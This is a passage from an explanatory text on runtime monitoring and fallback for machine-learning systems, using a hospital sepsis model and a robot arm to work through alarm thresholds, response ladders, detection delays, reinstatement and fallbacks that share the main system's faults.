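Simplex began as a way to upgrade software without stopping a factory. The usual safeguard is to run the same program on several computers and let the majority decide. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, point out that upgrading a minority of the computers then has no effect, while upgrading the majority makes the system fail if the new program has a bug. Simplex avoids this by letting the old and new programs give different answers, as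 long as both meet the safety requirements. In a demonstration, audience members rewrote the software that balanced an upside-down pendulum and added any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied the method to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

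### Simplex for learned systems

By 2026, researchers were using the same design for machine-learning components that nobody expects to verify. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, use a whole chain of learned perception, reasoning and planning as the capable component. The trusted controller may only brake, hover or limit speed. They distinguish shielding, which rejects or changes single actions while the learned system stays in control, from switching, which takes control away from it. They also warn that a threshold found by testing is evidence about past behaviour, not a formal guarantee.

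The trusted controller's limits also restrict the learned one, because the system has to switch while the trusted controller can still recover. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, loosen this restriction for mobile robots by choosing among several trusted controllers according to the situation. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults. *GURU* (2026) extends the pattern from one controller to a hierarchy of learned agents, with verified solvers as the trusted tier and a rules engine that decides between them.

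Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026) write in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* that the safety benefit of such a wrapper depends on which failures the monitor covers, how fast the switch is, what the fallback can do, and whether the fallback can fail for the same reason as the main system. The hospital has to answer the same questions about its sepsis model.

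### A ladder of responses

Many alarms are false or concern only some patients, so a choice between full operation and a complete stop is too crude for most of them. The hospital can prepare a series of intermediate steps instead.

| Step | For the sepsis model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Widen uncertainty or abstain | Show a range instead of one number, or no score for unfamiliar patients | Less useful predictions |
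| Restrict actions | Show alerts, but stop them from ordering tests automatically | Slower care |
| Refer to a person | A doctor reviews each case before anyone acts on the score | Staff time |
| Revert to a simpler model or rule | Use the earlier clinical rules | More errors than a working model |
| Stop | Raise no alerts | No help in finding sepsis |

Abstaining works well when the errors come from a recognisable group. Suppose the model errs on 30% of patients over 80, who make up a fifth of stays, and on 8% of the rest. The overall error rate is 12.4%, just over the limit. If the hospital withholds scores for patients over 80, the error rate for the remaining patients is 8%, but 40 stays a week need another form of assessment.

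Restricting actions suits agents. For example, the hospital's booking agent could keep its calendar access but need a person's approval to send messages. Referral to a person is the step that organisations most easily overestimate. If each review takes ten minutes, reviewing all 200 stays a week takes about 33 hours, nearly a full-time job. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, adds that an emergency button gives little protection if the operator lacks the information, training or time to use it.

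The last step, raising no alerts, can be less safe than using the old clinical rules. Its weighted loss is 0.50 per stay, compared with 0.40 for the rules, so stopping alerts makes sense only if the rules have failed too.

The steps can also come in a different order. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a first breach of a threshold narrows what the system may do, repeated breaches make it revert to a conservative policy, and a lasting high-risk state requires a person's approval before the system commits to anything. Its example is an AI system that orders stock. If the system's orders start to swing more than customer demand does, it reverts to a base-stock policy, an easily understood, decades-old rule of ordering just enough to bring stock back to a fixed level. Some faults justify skipping steps. If temperatures arrive in the wrong unit,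 for example, the hospital should withhold every affected score at once.

### What an alarm rule has to contain

When an alarm goes off at night, staff have no time to negotiate a response. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what each monitored condition should specify in advance: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to confirm or resolve the event. For the sepsis model, three such rules could look like this:

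| Item | Laboratory feed | Patient mix | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Lactate results reach the model | Patients resemble those of the same season in the reference data | At most 12% of decisions are wrong |
| Signal | Share of missing results, every hour | Betting test on the inputs, after every stay | Betting test on outcomes, every day |
| Threshold | 20% missing | Wealth of 100 | Restarting score of 10,400 |
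| Response | Withhold scores that lack lactate | Review 30 random charts and give borderline patients a second look | Revert to the clinical rules |
| Deadline | One hour | Three days | Same day |
| Responsible person | Engineer on call | Monitoring analyst | Named senior doctor |

The deadline for intervening depends on how quickly harm follows the fault. An alarm that arrives after the last chance to intervene is useless, however accurate it is. So a computer has to carry out the fastest responses, such as braking, on its own, while people handle those that leave time for judgement.

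When an act should never happen, the threshold for fallback should be a single occurrence. In December 2025, a US regulator disclosed that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had recalled vehicles over a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. Dai and colleagues point out that regulators treat passing a stopped school bus as a broken rule, which good average performance doesn't excuse. A monitor that waited for the rate of such events to exceed some tolerance would be testing the wrong hypothesis, because no rate above zero is acceptable.

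### Matching the response to the cause

After an alarm, the hospital can withhold scores or ask for a second look before it knows what went wrong, and it shouldn't leave a risky system unchanged just because the cause is uncertain. It does need to identify the cause before repairing the system, since the repair has to fit it.

| Cause | Repair that fits | Repair that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Broken lactate feed | Mend the feed | Retraining on the faulty data |
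| Sepsis is more common, with the same symptoms | Correct the probabilities | Retraining from scratch |
| Unfamiliar kinds of patients | Abstain for them and collect their labels | Recalibrating on the old patients |
| A new disease changes what symptoms mean | Revert, then retrain on new labels | Reweighting the old data |
| The vendor's update introduced a fault | Restore the previous version | New reference data |
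| A new definition of sepsis | Recode the outcomes | Any change to the model |

The second row shows that the right repair can be simple, requiring a good estimate of the new sepsis rate but no new model. In the bad winter, the odds of sepsis rise from 5/95 to 10/90, a factor of 2.11. If patients with sepsis look the way they used to, the hospital can multiply the odds behind each score by the same factor. A score of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 0.53, or a probability of about 35%. To keep raising alerts at a true risk of 30%, the hospital would lower its cut-off on the old scores to about 17%.

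The signals often don't identify the cause. WATCH's pair of martingales, for example, may not distinguish a broken instrument from a new kind of patient. Spotorno and colleagues note that in physical systems, too, sensor faults, outside disturbances and model errors can all produce the same gap between prediction and measurement. Before anyone retrains the model, an analyst should spend an hour or two comparing a few stored inputs with the original laboratory records.

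### What a slow alarm costs

Suppose a larger hospital has 50 stays a day, and its model's error rate jumps from 10% to 20%. The betting test needs about 104 labelled cases, and the hospital sees that many stays in about two days. If each label takes 30 days, the alarm comes after about 32 days. The model makes five more errors a day than before, so it makes about 160 extra errors before the alarm.

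In general, let r be the number of cases a day, Δ the rise in the error rate, n the number of labelled cases the test needs, L the wait for labels in days, and A the days between the alarm and the response. Then

extra errors = Δ × [n + r × (L + A)].

With the numbers above and an immediate response, this is 0.1 × (104 + 1,500), or about 160 errors. The test accounts for 10 of them, and the wait for labels accounts for 150. If a committee takes a week to act on the alarm, the delay adds 35 more.

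| Source of labels | Days to the alarm | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, at once | 2 | 10 |
| All cases, after 9 days | 11 | 55 |
| 10 random cases a day, reviewed by the next day | 11 | 57 |
| All cases, after 30 days | 32 | 160 |

A better test can prevent at most ten errors here, whereas a doctor who reviews ten random charts a day prevents about 100. The formula also shows that a stricter alarm threshold adds little to the total delay when labels are slow. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 52 cases to the test, which means one more day and five more errors. When labels already take a month to arrive, the monitor should therefore have a strict threshold, so that its alarms can justify expensive responses.

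Fast signals, such as a change in the inputs, are useful for cheap responses. How sure the hospital has to be depends on what the response costs if the model is fine. Reverting to the clinical rules then raises the loss from 0.28 to 0.40 per stay, a cost of 0.12. If the model's misses and false alerts have both doubled, its loss is 0.56, and reverting saves 0.16. If p is the chance that the model has failed, reverting pays when

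0.16 × p > 0.12 × (1 − p),

which means when p is above 43%. Now suppose that a second look at borderline patients costs the equivalent of 0.005 per stay, and removes a quarter of the extra loss from a failing model, or 0.07. It pays when p is above about 7%. If one alert in 11 is real, a single alert puts p at 9%. That is enough for the second look and far too little for reverting.

A weak signal can also shorten the wait for a strong one. If one alert in 11 is real, the odds that the model has failed are 1 to 10 after an alert. Reverting requires odds of 0.75 to 1, so further evidence has to multiply the odds by 7.5. The wealth of the bet that compares an error rate of 20% with one of 10% is a likelihood ratio, so it is the number by which the odds are multiplied. If the bet starts at the alert and the model has failed, its wealth reaches 7.5 after about 45 labelled cases, compared with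 104 for a wealth of 100. This shortcut has no guaranteed limit on false alarms. It also depends on the estimate that one alert in 11 is real and on the assumption that the error rate is either 10% or 20%. It therefore suits a response that the hospital can easily reverse.

After an alarm based on slow labels, the hospital also has a backlog of patients to review. In the 30-day case, 1,600 patients received predictions from a failing model before anyone knew. The hospital can identify these patients from the versions and times in the log, and some may still benefit from a second look.

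### A robot arm that stops on evidence

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few published experiments that connect an anytime-valid test to an automatic fallback and measure the result, in this case for a robot. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state of the robot a danger score. The score is never negative and is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe region. If the expected next score is never higher than the current one, the chance of ever leaving the safe region is at most the starting score, so a robot that starts with a score of 0.05 has at most a 5% chance of leaving.

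When developers learn B from data, the condition on the expected score can fail, for example because the real robot differs from the simulated one. The monitor bets that the score will rise. At each step it multiplies the gambler's wealth by

1 + λ × (B_new − B_old),

where λ is the size of the bet. If λ is 5 and the score rises from 0.10 to 0.14, the multiplier is 1.2. Ville's inequality limits false alarms as long as the certificate's condition holds.

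The researchers tested this on a robot arm controlled by a model that turns images and instructions into movements. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate and put a wine bottle on a rack. The researchers introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left a set workspace. When the alarm went off, the arm stopped and locked its brakes. The table shows the results for 180 faulty runs.

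| Response | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 6.7% |
| Stop at the alarm | 10.6% | 5.6% |
| Corrected control model | 0.6% | 56.1% |

Stopping prevented most of the unsafe runs and barely reduced the number of completed tasks, because the faulty robot rarely completed any. To make the robot useful again, the researchers had to correct the model's commands using the recorded runs. They tested the correction on the same faults and starting positions, so it may work less well on new ones.

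Stopping safely depended heavily on raising the alarm early. The monitor's threshold rose from 3.7 to 10 over the 300 steps of a run, which made early alarms easier to trigger. This raised the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of a false alarm from 10% to about 27% per run, although no fault-free run actually raised an alarm. With a constant threshold of 10, 22.2% of faulty runs were unsafe despite the stop, and with a threshold that started high and fell to 10, 36.1% were.

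Even the early threshold missed some failures. In certain runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence could build up. A statistical monitor can't catch faults that develop this quickly, so a robot also needs fixed limits on force, speed and position that operate independently of the monitor.

### Two burdens of proof

All the alarms described so far let the model run until the data show harm. An operator can instead let the model run only while the data show that it is safe. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong, but when there is little evidence, only the second keeps the model off.

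Suppose a hospital accepts serious errors in at most 1% of cases and wants 95% confidence that the model meets this limit. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no serious errors in n independent cases would be 0.99ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 299, so the hospital needs 299 cases without a serious error. Allowing one error raises the requirement to 473 cases, and allowing two raises it to 628. At 50 cases a day, collecting 299 takes six days, or 36 if labels take 30 days to arrive.

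A safe model can easily fail this test. If its true risk is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. With a risk of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. The hospital also has to decide in advance which 299 cases count. If it keeps testing until 299 cases in a row have no errors, even a model with a 2% risk will eventually pass.

The sepsis model errs far too often to meet a 1% limit, but the hospital can test whether its error rate is below 12%. A gambler now bets in the opposite direction, against the hypothesis that the rate is 12% or more. If the true rate is 10%, the gambler needs about 1,500 labelled cases to reach a wealth of 20, which corresponds to 95% confidence. At 200 stays a week, that takes seven and a half weeks. By then the first cases are nearly two months old, so the hospital has to keep repeating the test on recent data to have current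 evidence of safety.

Regulators usually apply the second burden before release and the first afterwards. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a formal version of the pre-release stage. An authority sets the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it applies to, and a statistical test must then show that the system's failure probability is below that limit. They demonstrate this on an automatic braking system. The approach usefully separates the decision about acceptable risk from the measurement. But the certificate covers only the stated range of inputs, so it no longer applies if the inputs drift outside that range.

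No such test can practically show that a failure rate is below a very low limit. According to Levy and Perl, flight-control functions in aircraft must fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Engineers have to support such claims through the system's design, and a simple trusted component makes that possible.

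Which burden of proof to use depends on what happens when the model is off. If there is a good fallback, it is reasonable to require continuous evidence that the model is safe. If the alternative is no sepsis detection at all, that requirement can cause more deaths than it prevents, because a lack of data would switch off a model that works. A hospital can also let the model run during normal operation unless there is evidence of a problem, and require evidence of safety only after an alarm.

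### Returning to normal operation

After a real failure, the hospital shouldn't return the repaired model to its old role just because the alarm has stopped. Once it has reverted to the clinical rules, the model makes no decisions, so a monitor that counts only wrong decisions will count none.

The 1995 Simplex report describes a good procedure for introducing a new component. The component first runs on live data while the system monitors its outputs without using them. It takes over once its outputs have settled, and the system can switch back if the change fails. The sepsis model could run silently in the same way while the clinical rules are in use. This would also prevent its alerts from prompting treatments that distort its error rate.

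With a limit of 12%, a model whose error rate has returned to 10% needs about 1,500 silent cases to show that it is below the limit. If the repair has lowered the rate to 8%, about 350 cases are enough, which takes less than two weeks. The model can then move back up the ladder one step at a time, for example with a doctor reviewing each alert at first. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* sets two conditions for restarting a robot: someone has resolved the original problem, and someone with authority has approved the restart.

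Repeated attempts to return a model to service need a limit, because each one is another chance to readmit a model that is still bad. As with vendor updates, the hospital can divide one error budget among the attempts or require a new diagnosis before each one. It also helps to make the limit for a return stricter than the limit for an alarm. If both limits are 12% and the true rate is close to that, the system may switch back and forth by chance, leaving staff unsure which rules apply.

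Strict conditions for reinstating the model make false alarms more harmful. If the model was fine all along, handling 1,500 stays under the clinical rules results in 1,500 × 0.12 = 180 units of loss, equivalent to 18 missed cases of sepsis. The hospital therefore needs a faster way to return to the model when the monitor itself caused the alarm. For example, if the cause was duplicate log entries, an analyst can remove them, recalculate the evidence from the start and reinstate the model the same day. The rule should define such cases beforehand and require a second person to confirm them, because a team that wants its model back will be tempted to find an error in the data.

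Systems that keep learning while in use must also deal with data collected during a fault. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health*, describe Oralytics, a clinical trial of an app for people at risk of dental disease. Twice a day, a learning algorithm decides whether to send each person a prompt about brushing, based on data from an electric toothbrush, the time and recent use of the app. The prompts affect how people brush, and the algorithm learns from the result, so a small fault can spread into later decisions. The researchers recommend that such systems log every decision, system state and error, and raise an alert when software malfunctions or a message fails to arrive.

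The algorithm both learns and decides, which suggests an extra step on the ladder. If the toothbrush data look wrong, the operator can freeze the learning and continue with the last trusted settings, or send prompts on a fixed schedule. Someone has to remove or mark the faulty data before learning resumes, or the repaired system will learn from them. A missed brushing prompt does little harm, so the damage to later decisions and to the trial's results may be the stronger reason for caution here.

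### When the monitor goes silent

A monitor that has stopped working raises no alarms, so on a dashboard it looks the same as one that has found no problems. If outcomes stop arriving, the gambler's wealth stays at its last value, and the failure goes unnoticed until someone checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways a monitor can fail, including stale data, wrong thresholds, interrupted services and too many alerts, and recommends that designers specify in advance what the system does when its monitor fails.

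The simplest protection is an alarm for missing data. At 200 stays a week, the hospital expects about 14 new entries in 12 hours, or seven if nights are half as busy. Even at the lower rate, the chance of no entries is below 0.1%, so a 12-hour gap almost certainly means a fault. Similarly, if outcome labels normally arrive within nine days and only half have arrived after twelve, the error-rate monitor should display "unknown" instead of its last estimate.

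A partial loss of outcome data is more dangerous than a complete one. Suppose outcomes from the intensive-care unit stop reaching the log, and the database records those patients as having no sepsis. The model's misses among them then count as correct decisions, so its error rate may appear to improve. The hospital can catch this by monitoring the share of labels from each ward. It can also repeat the pre-launch test alarm every week, this time feeding invented failures to a copy of the monitor.

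How long a model may run without a working monitor depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the model may run until someone shows harm, it could run unmonitored indefinitely. A reasonable compromise is to let it continue for a limited time, such as two weeks, and then switch to review by a doctor unless monitoring has been restored.

### When the fallback is unsafe or shares the fault

Stopping a system can cause harm. A robot arm fixed to a table can usually stop at once safely, but a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot can't. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends a response that depends on the task, such as putting the load down first. Similarly, if nurses have relied on sepsis alerts for three years and no longer do their own regular checks, switching the alerts off leaves patients with less protection than they had before the hospital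 adopted the model. Staff have to keep practising the old checks for them to remain a usable fallback.

A fallback can also depend on the part that broke. The old clinical rules may need the same lactate results as the model, in which case a broken feed disables both. Suppose the model and the rules each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000. If a tenth of the model's failures come from a shared feed that also disables the rules, both fail on about one day in 900.

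Extra copies don't help against such faults. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main worry about simultaneous failure is a software fault that every identical copy contains. The established defence there is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes a similar point about learned components, whose failures are often correlated. Dai and colleagues apply the point to hospitals that want one AI model to check another, since the checking model often shares the first one's data and blind spots.

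A model and its fallback can fail together when the world changes, even if their designs differ. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha show in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so the original Simplex's trusted controller may no longer work. Similarly, clinical rules that doctors wrote for ordinary patients may not work in an epidemic.

For example, suppose that in normal times the rules miss 25 of 50 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays and raise 150 false alerts, for a loss of 0.40. In the bad winter, the sepsis rate doubles and the model's loss rises from 0.28 to 0.48. A hospital that compares this with the rules' old loss of 0.40 will revert to the rules. But the rules now miss 50 cases per 1,000 stays and raise about 142 false alerts, for a loss of 0.64. The alarm was correct, but reverting to the rules would make care worse. To avoid this, the hospital can apply the rules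 to the stays in its log every week and compare both losses on the same patients before it switches.
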